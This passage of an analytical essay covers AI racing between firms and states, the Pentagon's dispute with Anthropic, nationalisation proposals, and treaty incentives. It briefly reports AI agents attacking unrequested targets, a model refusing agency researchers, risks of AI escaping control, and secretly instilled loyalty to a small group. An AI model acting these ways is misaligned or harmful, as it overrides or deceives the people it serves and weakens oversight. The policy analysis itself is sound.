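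In that sentence, Hegseth comes close to openly admitting that rivalry justifies taking more risk with AI. Teams in the race models make the same choice when they lower safety to gain speed. But the memorandum is mainly about how the military uses models that companies have already released, not how fast anyone builds more powerful ones. Every existing model is imperfectly aligned, so an army that waited for perfect alignment could not use any of them. Commanders also have to weigh the risk of faulty equipment against the risk of equipment arriving too late.

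Hegseth applied one rule to uses of AI with very different risks. If an assistant makes mistakes in a travel booking, the department loses some money. The strategy also covers AI agents that help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, where a mistake could kill civilians or start a wider war. A careful policy would accept more risk in booking travel than in managing battles.

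### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the same memorandum, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He put this order under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism", next to an attack on diversity policies, so his objections to suppliers' limits were partly ideological. Anthropic was already arguing with the department over the same demand.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a military contract worth up to $200 million. The contract allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic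 could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. After months of negotiation, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to allow every lawful use of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

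Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

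Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, and that lawmakers had written surveillance laws without anticipating what AI could do with information about Americans. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The department argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. Michael said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. In a crisis, people could die as a result. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) likewise stresses the uncertainty that commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful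 military uses of its technology.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new version first. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could ban its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

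A month later, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers interference by "any person". Two of the three judges thought the way Anthropic had trained Claude could limit military operations even if nobody at the company interfered. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

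According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had given similar evidence little weight because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. The third appeals judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

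Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was close to moving its classified work to other suppliers. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings favouring the executive since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

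### What the dispute was about

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or an AI race when they announced the ban. They wrote about who commands the armed forces and attacked Anthropic's politics. The courts did not attribute the ban to foreign competition either. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court thought they were responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

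Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" was part of a strategy for winning an AI race. But the United States was also at war with Iran, and the appeals court cited the "active military conflict" when it refused to suspend the designation in April. A government at war might insist on full control over its suppliers even if no other country were close behind in AI.

Competition between American firms may have mattered more. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. As in Gan's model of racing labs, one firm's restraint achieves little if its competitors take over the work.

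OpenAI says it has kept similar limits, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which the company said its contracts ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If those terms are binding, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had rejected from Anthropic, and the dispute may have affected the military's choice of supplier more than its use of AI. In a message to staff that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

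### Exemptions for national security

Anthropic's limits mattered partly because much of the law on AI does not cover military use. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

If a company trains a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus and sells it in the EU, the EU AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risk, and the European Commission can demand information or order it to withdraw the model. The Act imposes none of these duties on a European defence ministry that trains an equally dangerous model but keeps it for military work. The Act would apply if the ministry later let civilian hospitals use the system.

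The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an international convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that join must apply it to their public authorities, but they can choose how to address risks from private companies. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions.

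These exemptions for defence and national security are not good evidence that the AI race has weakened safeguards. EU countries kept control of their own national security long before the race began, and governments often leave defence out of civilian regulation. But the exemptions would matter more if a national government developed frontier AI itself. It could put a project beyond the reach of civilian regulators, without repealing any rule, by moving it from a company to a defence ministry. American states would face a similar problem, because they generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent.

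The government could write its own safety rules for the project, possibly stricter than the civilian ones. It would then be enforcing them on itself, as the US government did at its nuclear weapons plants.

### Rules that governments kept or added

Governments have introduced many AI rules since 2023, so rivalry does not always drive them to deregulate. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

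California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, while Trump was trying to limit state regulation of AI. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion. Broadband Breakfast reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November 2026, and that the company called the suit unfair. A month earlier, OpenAI had told the governor that it supported mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits.

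The history of New York's frontier AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, suggests that governments can weaken a rule for domestic reasons. After AI companies lobbied against the bill, the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois has restricted employers' discriminatory uses of AI since January 2026. That law protects workers but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

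China also regulates AI, although American campaigners often cite China as the reason not to regulate. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and the authorities must review many services before release. In July 2026, the government added rules on AI that imitates human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that, ahead of these rules, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their custom agents. China was therefore willing to restrict two of its leading AI companies.

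Many of the Chinese rules are meant to protect political control rather than prevent catastrophes. The government also softened the 2023 rules before adopting them and exempted AI that companies do not offer to the public, so a laboratory could develop a dangerous model for internal use without breaking the rules.

Even the Trump administration has added some safeguards. Under an order of June 2026, the National Security Agency runs voluntary tests of AI models before their release. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the companies had agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and create a board committee to oversee the work.

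The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise might lose public trust or the president's favour, but it would face no legal penalty and would not have to delay a model. The accord therefore adds little protection against a company that believes it is about to win the race. Biden's order, which Trump revoked, had required developers to hand over their test results, so the new federal safeguards are weaker in that respect.

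### How much to blame on rivalry

Hegseth's memorandum is the strongest evidence that competition between states has led a government to accept more risk from AI. If the United States had no military rival, speed would matter much less, and he would have had little reason to write the memorandum. It is less certain that the policy has made military AI more dangerous, because that depends on which tests and requirements officials have actually dropped.

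Rivalry probably strengthened the campaign against American state laws, but Trump and his allies in the industry would probably have opposed many of them anyway. In Europe, the standards were late, and economic competition then helped make a delay acceptable. The dispute with Anthropic had more to do with control of the armed forces, wartime needs and politics than with any foreign lead in AI.

Military secrecy may hide the cases in which rivalry has affected safeguards most. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive a test without telling the public, whereas a parliament that delays a law has to publish the new date. The board's records would be better evidence than speeches about China of whether competition has led the military to relax safeguards.

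## Would moving AI from firms to governments slow the race or speed it up?

Governments influence frontier AI mainly through the firms that build it. Some people want governments to take over the work, either to protect the public from the firms or to beat a foreign rival. The effect on the race would depend on how much control the government gained and what it wanted to do with that control.

### Forms of custody

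In June 2026, US officials held early talks with AI companies about acquiring shares in them. Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* describes a plan in which the firms would give up the shares voluntarily and American households might receive the returns. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, the shares could go into a fund like the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from the state's oil income. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI proposes a 5% stake to the US Government* reports that Sam Altman wanted all the leading American developers to make similar arrangements, and that the government had already bought almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of the top AI companies, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial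 stakes in AI industry*.

A fund with 5% of a company's shares and no votes receives part of the profits but has no say in when the company releases a model, so it does not have custody. Such a fund may even give voters a reason to want the company to move faster. Half of a company worth $1.4 trillion would be worth about $2,000 to each American. If a safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth, each American's stake would fall by about $200. People could lose far more in a catastrophe, but they would notice a smaller dividend immediately.

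In June 2026, the government also controlled access to AI models without owning any shares in the developers. OpenAI delayed the wider launch of its latest model at the administration's request. The administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models, then lifted the order after the company assured officials that it had made fixes.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts government stakes in firms, subsidies, military purchases, allocation of computing power and security vetoes as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. He cites India, which may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. China may be moving the same way. The Wire China reported that China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was close to investing in DeepSeek, in the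 laboratory's first round of outside funding. The money could help DeepSeek pursue AGI, or the state could use its influence to steer the laboratory towards the practical products that Beijing's plans emphasise.

A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions, however small its stake. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes proposals for golden shares that governments could use when public safety is at risk. A veto over releases would give a state control over one important decision while leaving the rest to the firm.

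Contracts can give a government more control over AI, but they can also speed up development. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and this was the first of its 32 recommendations. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for military orders, so suppliers would have to fill these orders before others. The recommendation includes no safety measures.

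In a merged national project, the government would have custody of nearly everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought this would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Governments could also share custody of a single project. The research organisation Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

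### What changes when the state takes over

A takeover would change several things at once, and they would not all push the same way.

| Change | Likely effect | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| One project replaces competing domestic firms | Slower | Teams inside the project compete with each other |
| Investors no longer press for early sales | Slower | Contractors still have shareholders |
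| Models are harder to steal | Longer lead, so more time for safety | Spies try harder and start sooner |
| The project pools chips and gets state money | Faster | Officials use the time gained for safety work |
| Officials add paperwork and approvals | Slower at home | A foreign rival catches up |
| The rival takes alarm | Faster abroad | The rival already assumed the worst, or lacks chips |
| Military aims replace commercial ones | Faster | A law requires a pause if tests go badly |
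| Secrecy deepens | Fewer outside checks | Independent testers get security clearance |
| The developer regulates itself | Weaker oversight | A separate agency can stop the work |

Ending the contest among domestic firms is the most obvious benefit. An American firm that delays a model by three months may lose customers to another American firm, while a national project would have no domestic competitor. Fewer projects also mean fewer chances of a disaster. If five independent projects each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. (The real difference would be smaller, because laboratories use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes.)

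Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project may have less of an advantage over separate firms than it seems, because regulation could slow those firms down too. Competition also sometimes improves safety. Firms look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors, and some customers will pay for a system they can trust. A single project would lose these incentives.

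The end of investor pressure matters most to people who think it has already corrupted the laboratories, such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what Google and Meta would do with AI and promised to develop it in humanity's interest. In their view, market incentives then turned both companies into ordinary corporations that protect their investors. Full public ownership would remove those investors, but a defence contract would leave them in place, and a contractor paid to deliver systems still has a reason to deliver them quickly.

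A military customer may be as impatient as an investor. In its 2026 strategy, the Pentagon told officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. If it ran a national AI project, it might apply the same judgment to developing new models as well as to using them.

Aschenbrenner thinks protection from theft is enough to justify a government project. He expects China to steal the best American models and research unless intelligence agencies help vet and monitor researchers and guard the data centres. Forethought agrees that a single project would be harder to steal from, but thinks it would also be a more tempting target. It could have more weak points than separate firms if it employed more people and used more buildings. Forethought therefore expects a single project to do more to protect models from terrorists and small states than from China, which has skilled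 spies and would have a stronger motive to steal from it.

The government can also protect several private developers without merging them. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the Justice Department set up a unit in November 2026 to guard American AI against foreign misuse. The attorney general said American innovators would continue to drive development.

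State money and pooled computing power would probably speed up an American project. Aschenbrenner imagines Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power plants. Khanna (2026), however, argues in *Who should own AI?* that bureaucracies favour caution and accountability over the trial and error that leads to breakthroughs, so nationalised laboratories might build safer AI but would very likely take longer. Either prediction could be right, depending on the form of custody. The commission's plan would leave private engineers in charge of the work and give them priority for supplies, which should make them faster. If officials had to approve each experiment, the work would slow down.

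Making the government both developer and regulator removes a check on the project. A regulator can order a private firm to stop work and take it to court if it refuses. If a ministry runs the project, an inspector who wants to stop it may have to persuade the minister who promised to finish it. Even a minority stake can weaken oversight. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or hold it liable for harm. He wants an independent fund to hold the shares with little or no voting power, and rules against bailouts and special treatment.

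### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is that it could pause without losing its lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, he expects AI to automate AI research, so that systems could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. During that period, researchers might need six months to make sure they could control the next system. A country with a two-year lead could take the six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it would almost certainly carry on. Aschenbrenner calls pausing in this way "cashing in" part of the lead.

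He doubts that private firms could do this, because each would fear the others and foreign spies might already have stolen their models. He also doubts that a treaty would hold, since a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded. He does not want a chief executive to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American armed forces under control, while AI firms' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested".

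In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader that is far enough ahead can take every safety precaution and still win. But ChinaTalk put the American lead at only six to seven months, so a six-month pause would use up almost all of it. Chinese developers stay that close partly by following American work. Better security would keep some of that work from them, so Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the laboratories is stronger than his case for merging them.

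A government with a lead must also be willing to give some of it up by slowing down. Forethought points out that if politicians justify a national project by the need to beat China, they may find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead than the separate firms would have had. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept going after they learned that Germany had no bomb. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks it would be better than leaving superintelligence to start-ups, and that it will happen anyway.

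Forethought disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers, but more than one can survive if sales cover those costs. Governments can also get involved through contracts. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner gives too little thought to a pause, is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic about avoiding nuclear war.

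### Forethought's case against merging

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western projects would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. It expects a merger to make China speed up and try harder to steal models, which would cancel much of the benefit. Its main objection is that a merger would concentrate power at home. The merged project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to sell its best systems, and it would work very closely with the government. A small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them.

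Whether this outweighs the benefits depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledges that it does not model the trade-off. Someone who put the risk at 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship for a small improvement in safety.

Forethought thinks the design of a project matters more than whether there is one or several. Under one option, a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt and sell models nearly as capable as the best. Under another, firms would stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. That would let the government control the pace of development without creating a monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead assumes a US project under direct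 government control and proposes seven features to make it safer.

### Provoking the rival

Katzke and Futerman warn that rivals might attack a superintelligence project before anyone finished it. That risk is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because it makes a long lead dangerous in itself.

If a rival is close enough behind to still hope to win, the leading government has little time to spend on safety. A larger lead would give it more time, but could also make war more likely. A rival that has lost hope of winning has more reason to attack, and it might expect a limited attack not to start a nuclear war.

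Secrecy would probably not solve this problem. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, Katzke and Futerman observe that a large project would use a lot of electricity and that foreign agencies would be tracking well-known researchers. A rival could therefore notice a project even if it were too secret for outside scientists to check.

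Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a conflict to start. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Forethought suggests that China might respond to a merged American project by blockading the island to slow the project down.

These warnings apply to an American superintelligence whoever owns it, because China would have as much to fear from a private company that had Pentagon contracts and was about to build one. A government takeover would alarm Chinese leaders more if it convinced them that the United States had become more determined to win or more likely to use AI as a weapon. If they already thought of OpenAI and Anthropic as part of the American state, they would learn little from a change of ownership. The argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually,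 because other states could then roughly keep up.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the US government to seize the AI companies in his October 2026 column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Anthropic had proposed that regulators block models that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he takes to mean that the company would tolerate smaller massacres. Some readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies' owners. Three days after the column, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted expropriation, and the article's subtitle suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

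Ackerman is also alarmed that AI firms are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would end private control, but it would hand the firms to the government that runs the armed forces and intelligence agencies. This would slow the race only if that government wanted to race less than the firms did.

On the left, much of the argument is about who should benefit from AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports going further than Sanders's plan for half the shares, and argues that executives who predict devastating job losses have little ground to object if the public takes part of their companies. A reply in the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), contends that the purpose of AI is to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that public ownership would not change this. Public ownership might not slow the race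 either, since a new owner with the same goal would have little reason to hold back.

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett want to nationalise parts of the industry. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can power cities or destroy them. Khanna replies that a government can't fence off AI as it can a reactor, because AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread around the world. He finds the comparison more convincing for the few most capable models than for chips or ordinary applications. Even for those models, he would rather have the state regulate the industry than take part in it.

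Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all of these plans. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and shares or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that competition among many firms reveals which technologies work, and that officials with a stake in AI would have to choose which firms and methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. David Sacks also opposed government stakes, though Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Trump hinted that he liked the idea.

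Government control would slow American AI if Thierer is right that it would stifle innovation. People who fear a catastrophe might welcome the delay, provided foreign developers taking fewer precautions did not use it to overtake the United States. At least one head of a leading AI firm has sympathised with government development. Futurism quotes Altman as saying in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought such a project unlikely at the time.

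### Two scenarios

This example uses invented numbers to show how the effects of a government takeover could combine. Suppose American firms are 12 months from a danger point, after which nobody can be sure of controlling the next system. Competition drives them across it without stopping, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. That chance halves with every extra six months of safety research before anyone first crosses the point, and doubles with every six months less. A national project with more money and chips reaches the point three months sooner than the firms, but the government can order a pause there.

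In the first scenario, China is 18 months behind and cautious. It neither attacks the American project nor speeds up in response to the takeover. The project reaches the danger point in month 9, pauses for a year and crosses it in month 21, nine months before China could. This gives safety researchers nine months more than they would have had under the firms, and the risk falls from 30% to 11%.

In the second scenario, China is only two months behind and starts its own national project in response, which also gains three months. The American project reaches the danger point in month 9, but its leaders are afraid to wait because China will reach it in month 11. Safety researchers have three months less than they would if firms were still in charge, so the risk rises to 42%. Even if the Americans waited the full two months, the risk would be 34%.

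| | United States at danger point | China at danger point | First crossing | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Month 12 | Month 30 or 14 | Month 12 | 30% |
| National project, long lead, cautious rival | Month 9 | Month 30 | Month 21 | 11% |
| National project, near parity, matching rival | Month 9 | Month 11 | Month 9 | 42% |
| National project, near parity, rival does not respond | Month 9 | Month 14 | Month 12 | 30% |
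| National project, long lead, no pause | Month 9 | Month 30 | Month 9 | 42% |

In this example, a takeover lowers the risk only if officials then pause for longer than the three months the project had already saved. A government with a lead of about six months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate, could do this by giving up most of that lead. A six-month pause would lower the risk to 21% even if China also gained three months.

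The 11% in the first scenario leaves out the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. If the long lead also created a slightly more than 20% chance that China would start a catastrophic war, the total risk would return to 30%. The good result therefore depends on a cautious rival, and a long American lead might make China less cautious.

The government could also get a pause without merging the firms, by ordering all of them to stop for a year at the danger point. They would reach that point in month 12 and cross it in month 24. With China 18 months behind, the risk would be 7.5%, lower than with a national project, because the government would get the pause without first speeding up the work. This would fail if the firms could evade the order or if spies stole their models during the pause. A merger makes more sense if the government cannot secure or supervise several firms at once.

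### When custody lowers the risk

A government that takes over AI development from firms lowers global risk if it makes developers wait longer than they otherwise would and no rival cancels out the delay. It needs a lead that spies cannot easily erase. Someone must have the power to stop the work even when victory seems close, and the people who test the systems should not report to the managers who want to finish them. The benefit is greatest where competition between domestic firms was the main reason developers were rushing.

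The risk stays about the same if the government gains money but little control, as with a small non-voting stake, or if contractors keep to the schedule they would have followed anyway. It can also stay the same if a government slows its own developers but a rival speeds up enough to offset this.

Government control of AI raises the risk if the state adds money and chips without adding a pause, or if the takeover leads a rival to believe it must match the project or attack it. The commission's programme comes closest to this description, because its declared purpose is to race and its proposals would remove two of the limits that slow developers down, those on money and supplies.

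## What can governments do about a shared risk that firms cannot?

Governments have more ways than firms to stop racing, even if rivalry gives both the same reasons to hurry. A government can order every developer in the country to slow down, so that none loses customers to another by obeying. It can also sign a treaty with a rival power, demand inspections, and respond to cheating with sanctions or force. A firm can promise to slow down, but it can't bind a foreign rival, and competition law may forbid it from making a joint promise with other firms. People who favour a role for governments can therefore accept that states misjudge how bad a catastrophe would be and still think states are better placed than firms to prevent one.

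### When firms can slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, the answer depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a disaster would end their profits. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

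Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do. If the firms moved only as fast as safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. In the model, racing is then worse for both firms if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 10%. Below that level, the firms do better by racing, however much harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

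Firms that have an understanding to go slowly also need to see each other's progress. A firm that can hide its work on a model for months can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer it can hide the work, the more it gains by breaking the understanding.

Dario Amodei wants firms to show restraint and governments to require it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

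1. Each firm gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
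3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Outside evaluators could reduce the secrecy that makes restraint fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they can't make an unwilling firm slow down. For that reason, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier firms the "most effective method of pacing" in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Since laws take time, he also wants firms to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

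*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law in November. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

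American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to sell less or hold back products, because customers would pay more and have less to buy. A court might treat a joint delay of new AI models the same way, even if the firms acted for safety. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, and also the form of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that this legal risk worries people inside the laboratories, and that Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

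*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to arrange a pause, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and stop work if the tests reveal dangerous capabilities. A legal duty largely avoids the antitrust problem, because firms that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other.

There is good reason for antitrust scrutiny. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel because only large firms could afford to comply with the new rules. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

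A government could deal with part of this problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, and by letting firms coordinate only under supervision. The United States allowed similar coordination in 2020, when it gave makers and distributors of medical supplies some protection from antitrust claims so they could work together during the pandemic.

### What makes a treaty hold

The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how treaties can survive without a court to enforce them. Such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning no country gains by leaving or staying out, and the remaining members would carry out the punishments they threaten.

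An example in the spirit of Barrett's models shows why cooperation between countries is hard. Suppose each country that takes a precaution pays 35 and brings a benefit of 10 to every country, including itself. No country would take it alone. If four countries take it together, each receives 40, pays 35 and gains 5. If one of them left, the other three would each receive 30 and pay 35, so they would stop too. The country that left would lose its gain of 5, so it has a reason to stay.

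But this treaty can't grow. A fifth country already receives 40 for nothing, and if it joined, it would keep only 15 after paying its share. In a world of 100 such countries, 96 would stay out, even though each would gain 965 if all joined.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when only two countries matter. If the precaution costs 15, each country loses 5 by acting alone and gains 5 if both act. If one stops, the other stops too, so neither has a reason to leave. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI would have this advantage. But the example assumes that each country immediately notices when the other stops, and that a country that cheats saves only the cost of the precaution. In an AI race, a country that cheats might go undetected for months and also win the race.

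### Ozone and carbon

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefit to Americans would have been about $1.4 trillion. Self-interest was therefore enough to make the United States act.

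Other countries still had a reason to leave the cuts in CFCs to the United States. Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade rules, which stopped members from trading in CFCs, and in some products that contained them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers. The threat was credible because carrying it out would do members little harm. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' extra costs of complying, and eventually every country joined.

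The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect the breach from air samples, without access to any factory. The emissions then fell as the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

Climate agreements have done less well. Cutting carbon dioxide is much more expensive than replacing CFCs, and each country receives only a small part of the benefit from its own cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, and paid no penalty for missing its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments choose their own targets. Nearly every country joined, but none faces a penalty for falling short, and the United States has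 left twice.

An AI catastrophe, like the destruction of the ozone layer, would do enormous harm to each country. A few countries also dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so they could offer chips only to states that accept inspections. The United States currently restricts chip exports to China but has not offered it better chips in return for limits on AI, so the controls give China no reason to accept such limits.

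The comparison with ozone is weaker when it comes to substitutes. Chemical companies could sell alternatives to CFCs, but a government that gave up more capable AI might have nothing equally valuable to replace it.

### Pausing alone

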